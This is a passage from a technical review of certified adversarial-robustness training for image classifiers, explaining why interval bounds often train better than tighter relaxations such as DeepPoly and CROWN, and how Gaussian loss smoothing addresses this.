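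The one exception, CROWN-IBP's lead of 0.7 points on the dense FashionMNIST network, is within the variation from random starting weights. When Jovanović and colleagues repeated the interval training with ten random seeds, the average was 41.5%, slightly above CROWN-IBP's single result. Averaging also almost removes the lead of interval training on the dense MNIST network, where 74.0% was the best of ten seeds and the average was 70.7%, compared with 70.5% for CROWN-IBP. On the convolutional MNIST network, the average was 86.1%, still more than ten points above CROWN-IBP.

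Comparing hBox with intervals directly tests the theorem. On the interval-trained convolutional MNIST network, hBox certifies 86.8%, the same as intervals, but training on hBox's own loss reached only 83.7%. On the dense network, the corresponding figures were 74.0% and 57.0%. Since weights with the higher hBox results exist, the shortfall must come from the training rather than the bound.

The CIFAR-10 results range from 20.0% to 29.0%, but the training conditions were less equal. Interval and CROWN-IBP training ran for 3,200 epochs, while hBox and DeepZ training ran for 240 and used random projections to approximate the bounds. The fairest CIFAR-10 comparison is between intervals at 29.0% and CROWN-IBP at 24.3%.

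CROWN ran out of memory on a network with only about 8,300 hidden neurons. Back-substituting the bounds of each of the 4,608 neurons in the second layer takes a coefficient for each of the 3,600 neurons in the first layer, then one for each of the 3,072 input values. By a rough count, the coefficients for the upper and lower bounds take about 250 megabytes per image if stored in full at four bytes each. Training, unlike verification, has to keep them until it has computed the gradient, so a batch of 50 images needs about 12 gigabytes, more than the graphics card's 11.

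Jovanović and colleagues also varied the starting weights, learning rate, optimiser and amount of data when training on MNIST. On the convolutional network, intervals beat CROWN-IBP, CROWN and DeepZ by at least eight points in all eleven variations, although hBox slightly beat intervals in two. Results on the dense network were less consistent: with the learning rate doubled, CROWN-IBP reached 70.3% and intervals 61.1%.

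### Could a weak certifier hide the gain?

Certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it might understate the benefit of training with a tight bound, because the resulting networks could be more robust than that bound can prove. On the convolutional MNIST network trained with DeepZ, an attack failed on 87.0% of the images, while DeepZ certified 69.8%. In principle, a complete verifier could have proved robustness on up to 87.0%, slightly more than the 86.8% for interval training.

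In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) removed this possibility by certifying every network with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that combines branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations. The table shows the certified accuracy of their three-layer convolutional networks after ordinary gradient training.

| Trained with | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
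|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23% | 77.23% | 37.69% | 25.72% |
| hBox | 88.18% | 57.86% | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 70.55% | 35.75% | 22.66% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 66.69% | 36.72% | 22.97% |

Interval training still gave the best result in every column. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, an attack on the DeepPoly-trained network failed on 66.70% of the images, and MN-BaB proved 66.69% robust, so a more precise verifier could prove at most 0.01 percentage points more. Interval training also gave higher accuracy on unmodified images, 91.02% against 85.70%, so the DeepPoly-trained network had not traded robustness for ordinary accuracy.

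Balauca and colleagues initialised all these networks with a method designed for interval training, which might have favoured intervals. But Jovanović and colleagues had tried three general-purpose initialisation methods on their convolutional MNIST network, and intervals performed best with each.

### Smaller perturbations

The advantage of training with intervals depends strongly on the size of the perturbation, ε. Jovanović and colleagues note that the paradox rarely appears at small ε. In their results for the dense MNIST network, certified accuracy was higher with DeepZ than with intervals at ε = 0.1 (92.5% against 89.5%) and ε = 0.2 (85.1% against 82.4%), but ten points lower at ε = 0.3. On the convolutional network, DeepZ led by 0.3 points at ε = 0.1 and trailed at ε = 0.2 and 0.3.

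Results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 conflict. Gowal and colleagues proved nearly equal upper limits on error, 49.98% with interval training and 49.96% with the tighter method. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP and used its bound throughout training at this perturbation size. The paper's largest network had a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.21% for the same architecture trained on intervals with the same loss weighting.

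Which bound trains better also depends on the network. On the three-layer network in the table, Balauca and colleagues found intervals one point ahead of DeepPoly at ε = 2/255. On a five-layer network, ordinary gradient training with DeepPoly reached a certified accuracy of 53.16%, and interval training reached 45.36%. Both networks were certified with MN-BaB. For the interval-trained network, the attack failed on the same share of images that MN-BaB certified, so a stronger verifier could not have raised its certified accuracy.

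De Bartolomeis and colleagues found a similar reversal when they limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Of the certified training methods they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with the DeepZ relaxation gave the lowest error under attack and interval training the highest. They chose small perturbations because certified training fails to produce useful networks at larger ones.

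### Current practice

Interval bounds are still the standard choice for training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent leading methods are built on interval bound propagation (IBP), and that most combine it with adversarial examples. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes using intervals for training, with tighter bounds used in the branch-and-bound verifiers that certify the finished network.

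Small differences between published training methods are less reliable. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over the training settings of each of several interval-based methods, including CROWN-IBP. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published results on both ordinary and certified accuracy. With equal tuning, recent progress was much smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially for larger perturbations.

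## Why tighter bounds make harder optimisation problems

Gradient training changes the weights in small steps, so it works best when each step changes the loss by a small and predictable amount. Interval bounds never jump as the weights change, but DeepPoly, CROWN-IBP and hBox bounds do, and DeepZ bounds can curve sharply. Experiments show that large jumps can ruin training, but not how much of the accuracy gap comes from jumps, curvature or something else.

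### One neuron with one adjustable bias

Take a network with a single input x in [-1, 1] and a single adjustable bias w:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For w between -1 and 1, the ReLU's input ranges over [w - 1, w + 1]. The ReLU outputs 0 at x = -1, so the true minimum of y is always 1. The three methods bound this minimum as follows:

- Intervals give 1 for every w, which is exact.
- DeepPoly uses the lower slope 0 if w is at most 0, which also gives 1. If w is positive, the input range is mostly positive, so DeepPoly uses slope 1. Then y is at least x + w + 1, whose minimum is w.
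- DeepZ uses the slope λ = (w + 1)/2. Its lower line is lowest at x = -1, where it gives (w + 1)(w - 1)/2 + 1 = (w² + 1)/2.

| Lower bound on y | w = -1 | w = -0.5 | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepZ | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.625 | 1 |

The interval bound is flat as w varies, and the DeepZ bound is a shallow bowl. The DeepPoly bound is flat up to w = 0, drops to 0 just after it, and then climbs back to 1. Intervals are the tightest of the three here, although they are the loosest on whole networks trained in the ordinary way. A single neuron has no dependencies for intervals to lose, so the slanted lines in the relational methods only loosen the bound.

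The jump makes the gradient misleading. At w = 0.1, the DeepPoly bound is 0.1 and rises with w, so a gradient-based optimiser maximising the bound will increase w. Increasing w by 0.1 raises the bound to 0.2, but decreasing it by 0.1 would raise the bound to 1. On the other side of the jump, the bound is flat, so its gradient is zero and doesn't reflect the nearby drop. If another part of the loss pushes w from slightly below 0 to slightly above it, the bound falls from 1 to almost 0.

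Balauca and colleagues use the same neuron to show the opposite failure, with the bound as the loss to minimise. An optimiser that starts at a positive w decreases w, steps past 0 and lands on the flat part. The loss there is 1, its maximum over the range, and the gradient is zero, so the optimiser stays there.

### Where the jumps come from

DeepPoly and CROWN bounds can jump when an unstable ReLU's input range [l, u] changes so that u passes -l, because the slope of the lower line switches between 0 and 1. *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* (Jovanović, 2022) gives the example of a ReLU whose input lies in [-5, 8]. As u falls from 8, the lower slope stays at 1 until u reaches 5, then becomes 0, and the line's value at the left end of the range jumps from -5 to 0. If the switch happens at the range [-r, r], the neuron's lower bound jumps by r. Larger perturbations widen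 the ranges and therefore the jumps, which fits the finding that interval bounds do better mainly at large ε.

CROWN-IBP makes the same switch during its final back-substitution, but its hidden intervals never jump because they come from IBP. In CROWN, a jump at an early ReLU also changes the intervals of later neurons, and therefore the lines that bound them.

hBox jumps for a different reason. It replaces an unstable ReLU by an interval, but copies the input's formula once the ReLU is always positive, so the link between input and output appears suddenly at l = 0. The neuron above hides this, because both treatments give the same minimum at that point. To expose it, Jovanović and colleagues take two ReLUs that both receive x + w and subtract one from the other. The true result is always 0. While w is below 1, hBox gives each ReLU the separate range [0, 1 + w], so its lower bound on the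 difference is -(1 + w), which approaches -2. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable, the two formulas cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. The interval bound stays at -2 from there on. hBox is never worse than intervals in this example, and it jumps because it suddenly becomes much better.

Jovanović and colleagues also prove that interval and DeepZ bounds are continuous in the weights. The proof for intervals is short because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's using sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, all of which are continuous.

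The DeepZ bound is continuous, even where a ReLU changes between stable and unstable. At that point, the two lines of the strip merge into the ReLU's exact output. As l rises to 0, the slope λ = u/(u - l) approaches 1 and the vertical gap -λl approaches 0, so both lines become y = x. As u falls to 0, λ and the gap both approach 0, so both lines become y = 0. Back-substitution also swaps the upper and lower lines when a coefficient changes sign, but this causes no jump because the coefficient is 0 at that point.

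The jumps occur in real networks too. Jovanović and colleagues took a five-layer MNIST network with ordinary training, moved the first layer's weights along the gradient of one output's lower bound, and plotted that bound at ε = 0.15. The bound jumped with hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, most often with CROWN, but not with intervals or DeepZ.

They then looked for jumps in the loss during certified training. Every 50 steps, they computed the loss on 100 inputs at 500 points on a short line through the current weights. They counted a jump wherever the loss changed more than about ten times as much between two neighbouring points as it did on either side. With hBox, the loss jumped mostly at the start, when many ReLUs were changing between stable and unstable. With CROWN, it jumped more later on, because a larger share of the ReLUs stayed unstable.

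After training, networks trained with CROWN or hBox had far fewer jumps than the others, yet they still certified poorly. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the jumps had already impaired learning earlier in training. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the jumps had done no harm.

### Sensitivity: how the degree of a bound grows

DeepZ has no jumps but still trains worse than intervals at large ε. To explain this, Jovanović and colleagues introduce a second property, sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by δ in the direction of the gradient and keep all other weights fixed, so every later bound becomes a function of δ. This function is a ratio of two polynomials on each range of δ where no sign or ReLU state changes. Its degree is the larger of the two polynomials' degrees, and the sensitivity is the highest degree that the output bounds can have.

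Interval bounds on the first layer are linear in δ. Later affine layers add constant multiples of these bounds, and a ReLU either keeps a bound or replaces it with 0. These steps don't raise the degree, so the sensitivity is 1. hBox also has sensitivity 1, because it only copies formulas and inserts intervals.

DeepZ raises the degree because its slope u/(u - l) is a fraction made of bounds. For a network with M neurons in every layer, the derivation goes layer by layer:

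1. After the first affine layer, the bounds have degree 1.
2. At the first ReLU layer, λ is a ratio of two expressions of degree 1. Multiplying it by the ReLU's input gives degree 2.
3. The next affine layer adds M such fractions. Putting them over a common denominator can multiply the degree by M, which gives 2M.
4. At the next ReLU layer, suppose the bounds have degree N. Dividing u by u - l combines two fractions, so λ can have degree 2N, and multiplying by the input gives 3N.
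5. The affine layer after it multiplies the degree by M again, so every further pair of a ReLU layer and an affine layer multiplies it by 3M.

Let L be the number of layers, counting affine and ReLU layers separately. Then B = floor(L/2) - 1 such pairs follow the third layer, and the degree is at most

2 · 3^B · M^(B+1).

CROWN has the same limit because it uses the same upper line. CROWN-IBP computes its slopes from intervals, so they keep degree 1 and a ReLU layer raises N only to N + 1. The table shows the limits for M = 100 and L = 5, where B = 1.

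| Highest possible degree after | Intervals, hBox | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Affine layer 3 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| ReLU layer 4 | 1 | 201 | 600 |
| Affine layer 5 | 1 | 20,100 | 60,000 |

These upper bounds on the degree are loose because the derivation gives every fraction its own denominator, while all the neurons in layer 3 are sums over the same M ReLUs and share their denominators. Counting each shared denominator once lowers the upper bound to (M + 1)² = 10,201 for DeepZ and CROWN, and to 2M + 1 = 201 for CROWN-IBP. Stable ReLUs lower it further. The contrast with interval bounds remains, but a figure such as 60,000 results more from the counting method than from the loss itself.

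The degree also doesn't measure the number of local minima. Balauca and colleagues treat sensitivity as a proxy for that number, but a high degree only makes many minima possible. For example, δ^60,000 has a single minimum. An interval loss has degree 1 on each piece but can still have many local minima, because it has many pieces that meet at kinks. The degree also doesn't reflect the coefficients, which matter too, as Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge.

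The same caution applies to their plot of sensitivity during training, which shows DeepZ as highly sensitive from very early on. They calculated this sensitivity by counting the ReLU layers with at least one unstable neuron and putting that number into the formula, rather than measuring it on the loss.

Two small experiments show more directly how an optimiser can get stuck. Jovanović and colleagues used random networks with one input and two hidden layers of ten neurons, and adjusted the first layer to raise an output's lower bound. In one network, DeepZ's bound was above the interval bound at every point they plotted, but the optimiser stopped at a poor local maximum of the DeepZ bound and reached a lower value than it did with the interval bound. In another, the optimiser stepped over a jump in the CROWN bound and never recovered. They sampled a number of networks and picked the clearest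 cases, so the experiments show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

### Smoothness of the loss during training

A year earlier, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) had studied the same puzzle in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* by measuring how the loss behaved during training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs without perturbations, then raised ε to 8/255 over the next 120. They compared intervals, CROWN-IBP and Wong and Kolter's bound, which is the same as DeepZ's.

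Early in training, the tighter methods had lower losses, at 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for the DeepZ bound, compared with 1.64 for intervals. But by the end, the interval-trained network had the lowest verified error of the three, though by less than three percentage points.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction at each step, and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. With interval bounds, the loss varied little throughout. The gradients of the DeepZ loss were unstable early in the ramp-up, and those of the CROWN-IBP loss were unstable in the middle. When successive gradients point in different directions, optimisers that average recent gradients lose much of their advantage, and the result depends more on the learning rate.

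They also offer a theoretical reason. Back-substitution ends with a linear bound g·x + b, where g holds the coefficients on the inputs. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient of the loss can change between two nearby sets of weights. The limit has three terms:

- one proportional to ε and to the rate at which g changes with the weights;
- one proportional to the change in that rate;
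- one proportional to the distance between the two sets of weights.

Interval bounds are plain numbers, so g is zero and only the last term remains. For the other methods, the first term grows with ε. This again matches the pattern that tighter methods do worse at large perturbations.

The proof assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that certain quantities change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP violate this assumption because their bounds are discontinuous. The theorem therefore does not cover CROWN-IBP, one of the two relational methods in Lee and colleagues' training comparison.

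Intervals also violate the assumption that the gradient of b changes gradually, because for intervals b is the whole bound, and its gradient jumps at every kink. The theorem also gives each method only an upper limit, and a smaller upper limit for intervals does not prove that their loss is smoother. The measurements during training are better evidence than the theorem.

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the lower slopes in CROWN-IBP. They chose each unstable ReLU's slope at random from 0 and 1, with different probabilities in each run. The loss became smoother as more slopes were 0. When all of them were 0, the loss was very smooth, but the bounds were looser and the trained network was worse than with ordinary CROWN-IBP, so a smooth loss is not enough without tight bounds. A bound they designed to be tight and give a smooth loss led to a lower verified error than intervals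 in all twelve of their comparisons.

### Repairing one property at a time

If jumps and sensitivity make optimisation harder, removing them should help, so Jovanović and colleagues searched for relaxations without them. They combined candidate lower and upper lines for each of the three states of a ReLU (always off, always on and unstable). They dropped the unsound combinations, along with any for which another combination was provably tighter and no worse on jumps or sensitivity. They added versions that switch gradually between lines and versions that take hidden-layer intervals from IBP, then trained a dense and a convolutional MNIST network with each relaxation.

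Almost every repair damaged something else. The table shows what happened to CROWN.

| Change to CROWN's lines | Improvement | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower slope always 0 when unstable | No jump at u = -l | New jump at l = 0, slightly looser |
| Lower slope always 1 when unstable | No jump at u = -l | New jump at u = 0, slightly looser |
| Lower slope 0 when unstable, constant l when always on | No jumps | Looser, but still tighter than intervals |
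| Lower slope 1 when unstable or always off | No jumps | Extremely loose |
| Lower slope 0 and upper slope 1 when unstable | Sensitivity 1 | Looser, and still has jumps |

In the single-neuron example, fixing the lower slope at 1 makes the lower bound on y equal to w for every w above -1, which removes the jump at w = 0. But at w = -1 the ReLU switches off for every input, and the bound jumps between -1 and the exact value of 1. This jump is twice as large as the one at w = 0. Keeping slope 1 even when the ReLU is off removes the new jump too, but the bound is then w everywhere. At w = -3 the bound is -3, although y is always 1.

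hBox behaves in much the same way. Bounding an unstable ReLU between x and x - l removes the jump at l = 0 but creates one at u = 0. Using these two lines for ReLUs that are always off makes the bound continuous. It also reduces the area measure of tightness to 0.00 on a network where plain intervals score 0.73.

Some of the modified relaxations did better than the originals, but none beat intervals on either network. The versions of CROWN with neither jumps nor high sensitivity had lost most of their tightness, so the search never included the most important case, a relaxation that is tight, continuous and insensitive. Jovanović and colleagues leave open whether one exists.

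### Varying looseness and jumps separately

Comparing existing relaxations changes many things at once. For a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues took interval bounds and made them worse on purpose, in two ways. LooseIBP-C widens the interval before every ReLU from [l, u] to [l - ω, u + ω]. It has no jumps, and ω controls how loose it is. LooseIBP-DC instead uses

[l - ω(⌈Fl⌉ - Fl), u + ω(Fu - ⌊Fu⌋)],

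where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The extra width at each end moves between 0 and ω and jumps whenever Fl or Fu passes a whole number. Increasing F therefore adds jumps without changing the average looseness much. For the same ω, this version is always tighter than LooseIBP-C.

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, averaged over four random seeds. A score of 11.3% means training failed completely.

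| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 1.5 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 85.4% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 73.4% | 45.4% |
| F = 1 | 85.8% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 78.3% | 73.8% |
| F = 10 | 85.8% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 32.7% |
| F = 100 | 86.1% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 68.0% | 20.1% |
| F = 1,000 | 86.1% | 81.9% | 57.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The first row shows that looseness does harm on its own. Tighter bounds are worth a few jumps, since F = 1 does better than the version without jumps in every column. But when the jumps are large (ω = 1.5), increasing their number from F = 1 to F = 1,000 reduces certified accuracy from 79.6% to 11.3%, with roughly equal looseness. When the jumps are small (ω = 0.5), the same increase reduces it by only 1.2 points.

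This is the best evidence that jumps can cause training to fail, but F also makes the bound steeper between jumps. The rounded terms are constant there, so the widened bound changes 1 + ωF times as fast as the original one. At ω = 1 and F = 1,000, the slope is about a thousand times steeper at every ReLU layer. The failures may come partly from these steep slopes, which CROWN and hBox do not have. The experiment also does not measure how large or frequent the jumps in CROWN and hBox are on this scale.

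### Other explanations

According to an older hypothesis, which Jovanović and colleagues trace to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, tighter relaxations over-regularise the network. Regularisation pushes training towards simpler networks, for example ones with smaller weights, and too much of it leaves the network with too little capacity to classify well.

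The hypothesis fits some results, such as those for the convolutional MNIST network trained for ε = 0.3, where accuracy on unmodified images was 95.9% with intervals and about 92.5% with DeepZ and CROWN. It does not fit others, such as those on SVHN, where CROWN-IBP reached 65.8% on unmodified images and intervals only 41.6%, although intervals had the higher certified accuracy. The SVHN comparison is uneven, because CROWN-IBP kept some weight on the ordinary loss until the end of training. Balauca and colleagues point out that interval training is itself known for severe regularisation. The hypothesis can therefore explain why intervals perform better only if tighter methods regularise even more, and it would also need to include a reason why they do.

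Lee and colleagues suggest that over-regularisation is linked to the shape of the loss. Certified training starts with small perturbations, where tight bounds give a low loss. If the loss is also rough, the optimiser may settle on weights that suit small perturbations and never reach those needed for large ones, which may leave the network with small weights and little capacity. In the learning curves, tight methods start ahead and finish behind, as we would expect if this explanation were right. But the curves don't establish the cause, because a bound that becomes too loose as perturbations grow would produce similar ones.

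De Bartolomeis and colleagues focus on the number of unstable neurons to explain why certified training does worse than adversarial training. That is a different gap, but the number of unstable neurons matters here too. In one experiment, a network with 100 hidden neurons classified points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, in ten dimensions. Training with the DeepZ relaxation fell further behind adversarial training as the perturbations grew and as the spheres moved closer together, and both changes also make more neurons unstable. With the spheres at their closest, it was about 30 percentage points behind on unmodified points and 35 under attack.

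The difficulties described so far (the looseness of the relaxations, the switch in CROWN's slope, the jump in hBox and the fractions in DeepZ) all arise at unstable neurons or when a neuron becomes stable. The number of unstable neurons would therefore correlate with poor training whichever of these difficulties caused it.

Unequal tuning could also account for part of the gap. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found in *CTBench* that researchers often evaluated certified training methods with different schedules and systematically under-tuned settings. Kaulen and colleagues add that reporting a single setting per method can mislead, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues tuned all five relaxations on MNIST, and the largest gaps there are too wide for unequal tuning to be a likely explanation.

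### Cause and correlation

hBox certifies more images on networks trained with intervals than on networks trained with its own loss, so the optimisation must be at fault. Since hBox has a sensitivity of 1, the jumps are the obvious suspect.

The evidence that harder optimisation explains the gap is weaker for DeepZ and CROWN. On the convolutional MNIST network trained with intervals, both certify far fewer images than intervals do. The weights that interval training finds therefore look poor under the DeepZ or CROWN loss, and even a perfect optimiser might avoid them. Part of the gap may come from relaxations that are loose on such networks, rather than from optimisation.

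We cannot tell these possibilities apart from the ranking of the five relaxations. Intervals are the only relaxation with both continuity and low sensitivity, so any other feature unique to intervals would fit the results equally well. The number of flaws does not explain the rest of the ranking. CROWN-IBP has both flaws and DeepZ has only one, yet CROWN-IBP reached a higher certified accuracy in all six of Jovanović and colleagues' main comparisons. They suggest that the degree itself could explain this, since its upper limit is lower for CROWN-IBP. That is plausible, but with so few relaxations it is easy to find a measure that fits.

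A better test keeps the relaxation and changes only the smoothness of the loss. Balauca and colleagues did this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which usually improved training with DeepPoly. This supports the view that the shape of the loss matters, although they say it is unknown whether discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes.

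## Ways to train with tight bounds

DeepPoly can train better networks than interval bounds if the training algorithm averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. The gain appears mainly at small input perturbations, and DeepPoly takes too much computation for the larger networks that reach the highest certified accuracy. Those networks are still trained with interval bounds, which current methods combine with adversarial examples to make them less strict.

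### From linear bounds to intervals during training

CROWN-IBP's inventors mostly used its bound as a starting point for interval training. In the loss, Zhang and colleagues replace each margin with

(1 - β) · (interval bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound).

Both bounds are always at or below the true smallest margin, so their weighted average is too, and the loss stays a sound upper bound for every β from 0 to 1. Training starts with β = 1 and lowers it to 0 while ε rises to its target.

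Interval bounds cause most trouble early in training, and linear bounds cause it later. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on Wong and Kolter's bound, the weights in one layer did not grow. They began to shrink once ε reached about 0.2, and the verified error started to climb at about the same point. With CROWN-IBP training, the weights kept growing.

On the largest CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the schedule gave a verified error of 66.94%, compared with 71.22% for intervals alone. The error on unmodified images fell too, from 59.41% to 54.02%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verified error fell from 8.47% to 7.02%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 until the end of training.

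Later researchers often dropped the transition as unnecessary. But when Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP automatically, the final value of β strongly affected certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. The best values were higher at 2/255 and close to 0 at 8/255, which agrees with the original choices.

### Training layer by layer with zonotopes

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, combines zonotopes with adversarial training. It begins with ordinary adversarial training. It then freezes the first layer, encloses that layer's possible outputs in a zonotope, and trains the remaining layers on the worst point an attack finds inside the zonotope. It repeats this for each subsequent layer.

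Suppose COLT has frozen the small network up to x5 and x6. The zonotope for this pair contains the point (1.5, 1.5), where x7 is 3, although no input takes x7 above 2. COLT then trains the later layers to give the right answer even at such impossible points, which makes the finished network easier to verify. Because the layers that shape the zonotope are frozen, training doesn't have to compute how the zonotope changes with their weights.

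COLT did well at small perturbations, but Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, point out that training one layer at a time adds a lot of computation.

### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

Balauca and colleagues keep the tight bound and change the loss instead. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss L(θ) at weights θ by its average over nearby weights:

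L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e),

where e adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every weight.

The single-neuron network from the previous section shows the effect. DeepPoly's lower bound there is 1 if w is at most 0 and w otherwise. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ for its density, the smoothed bound is

1 + (w - 1)·Φ(w/σ) + σ·φ(w/σ).

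| Lower bound | w = -0.2 | w = -0.1 | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| DeepPoly, smoothed with σ = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Smoothing turns the jump into a steep but continuous slope. At w = 0.1, the original bound has gradient 1, which leads an optimiser away from the higher values on the other side of the jump. The smoothed bound has gradient Φ(1) - φ(1)/0.1, or about -1.58, which leads the optimiser towards them.

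Smoothing removes jumps because the smoothed loss at θ is the integral, over all weights v, of L(v) times a normal density centred at θ. Moving θ only shifts the density, which changes smoothly. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable as long as the original loss doesn't grow too fast. They also prove that smoothing makes local minima shallower, so an optimiser is less likely to get stuck in one.

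The theorem does not guarantee that smoothing leaves the best weights unchanged. If σ is too large, smoothing can move the lowest point or flatten the loss altogether. In plots for a three-layer network, σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum of the DeepPoly loss in place, σ = 0.00005 removed it, and σ = 0.0005 made the loss almost flat. The plots follow a single direction in one network and are a poor guide to the best σ for training, which was between 0.001 and 0.01.

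### Two estimators of the smoothed gradient

Computing the average exactly would take too long, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient from random samples. One estimator, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), uses only values of the loss. It draws a random change e, computes the loss at θ + e and θ - e, and multiplies e by the difference between the two losses. On average, the sum of these products over many draws is proportional to the gradient of the smoothed loss.

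The other estimator, RGS (randomised gradient smoothing), averages the ordinary gradient over several random changes to the weights. It needs far fewer samples than PGPE but doesn't account for the jumps in the bound. For example, in the single-neuron network at w = 0.1, changing w by 0.2 in each direction gives a bound of 0.3 at w = 0.3 and 1 at w = -0.1, so PGPE's estimate correctly points towards smaller w. The gradients at these two points are 1 and 0, so RGS averages them to 0.5 and points towards larger w.

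More samples don't correct RGS's estimate, which approaches Φ(w/σ). At w = 0.1 this is 0.84, but the correct value is -1.58. The missing term, -φ(w/σ)/σ, comes entirely from the jump, which doesn't affect the gradients on either side of it. RGS therefore behaves as if the bound were the continuous function 1 + max(0, w). Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS lacks PGPE's guarantee for discontinuous losses. RGS can still find good weights if the continuous part of the loss has its minima in roughly the same places as the whole loss.

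PGPE's guarantee takes a great deal of computation. The main experiments used 256 loss evaluations per step, in 128 pairs, so each estimate covers only 128 directions in a space of more than 5,000 weights. On MNIST, training with 256 evaluations took 304 GPU hours and gave 94.19% certified accuracy. Training with 1,024 evaluations took 1,192 GPU hours and gave 94.50%. RGS used two samples per step, which doubles the computation of ordinary training, and was up to 40 times as fast as PGPE.

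### What smoothing achieved

The table gives certified accuracy for the three-layer networks that Balauca and colleagues trained with PGPE. The last row repeats their result for intervals with ordinary gradients. MN-BaB again certified all the networks.

| Trained with | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, PGPE | 87.02% | 74.00% | 34.09% | 21.75% |
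| hBox, PGPE | 90.57% | 70.52% | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP, PGPE | 90.23% | 71.95% | 37.51% | 21.40% |
| DeepPoly, PGPE | 91.53% | 74.28% | 38.95% | 22.19% |
| Intervals, ordinary gradients | 91.23% | 77.23% | 37.69% | 25.72% |

With PGPE, DeepPoly beat intervals in all four settings, so the paradox disappears when both use the same smoothed training. But this is partly because PGPE lowered the interval results by three to four points in every setting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGPE also lowered DeepPoly's result, from 22.97% to 22.19%, and DeepPoly led only because the interval result fell further. At both large perturbations, intervals with ordinary gradients remained about three points ahead of DeepPoly with PGPE.

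PGPE helped most clearly on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 66.69% to 74.28%. Smoothing may not account for all of the gain, since the PGPE runs started from an adversarially trained network and the ordinary runs did not.

Because PGPE needs no gradients, it can also train on bounds that a machine learning library cannot easily differentiate. Balauca and colleagues used it to train an MNIST network of 1,100 weights on α-CROWN bounds, with one step of slope tuning, at ε = 0.1. The network reached 85.15% certified accuracy, slightly above the 85.00% for DeepPoly with PGPE. Training with ordinary gradients reached 82.46% with intervals and 68.47% with DeepPoly.

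RGS made it practical to train larger networks. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 54.91%. MTL-IBP, a leading method that mixes interval and adversarial losses, reached 53.81% on the same network after careful tuning. DeepPoly reached 53.16% with ordinary gradients, so smoothing accounts for only a small part of its lead over plain intervals here.

On the three-layer CIFAR-10 network, RGS outperformed PGPE, 41.14% to 38.95%. Balauca and colleagues attribute this to PGPE's small number of directions and short training runs. The result is also a reason to doubt that jumps are the only problem, because RGS improves training without correcting for them. Averaging may help mainly by steadying gradients that vary erratically between jumps.

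Neither estimator solved the problem of large perturbations. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.25% certified accuracy, compared with 29.12% for intervals. Training first with intervals and then with DeepPoly and RGS gave 29.25%, still below MTL-IBP's 29.62%. This two-stage training worked better on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where it raised certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69%, level with MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large regions make so many neurons unstable that a network needs the strong regularisation of interval training to be verifiable.

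### Computation limits the size of the network

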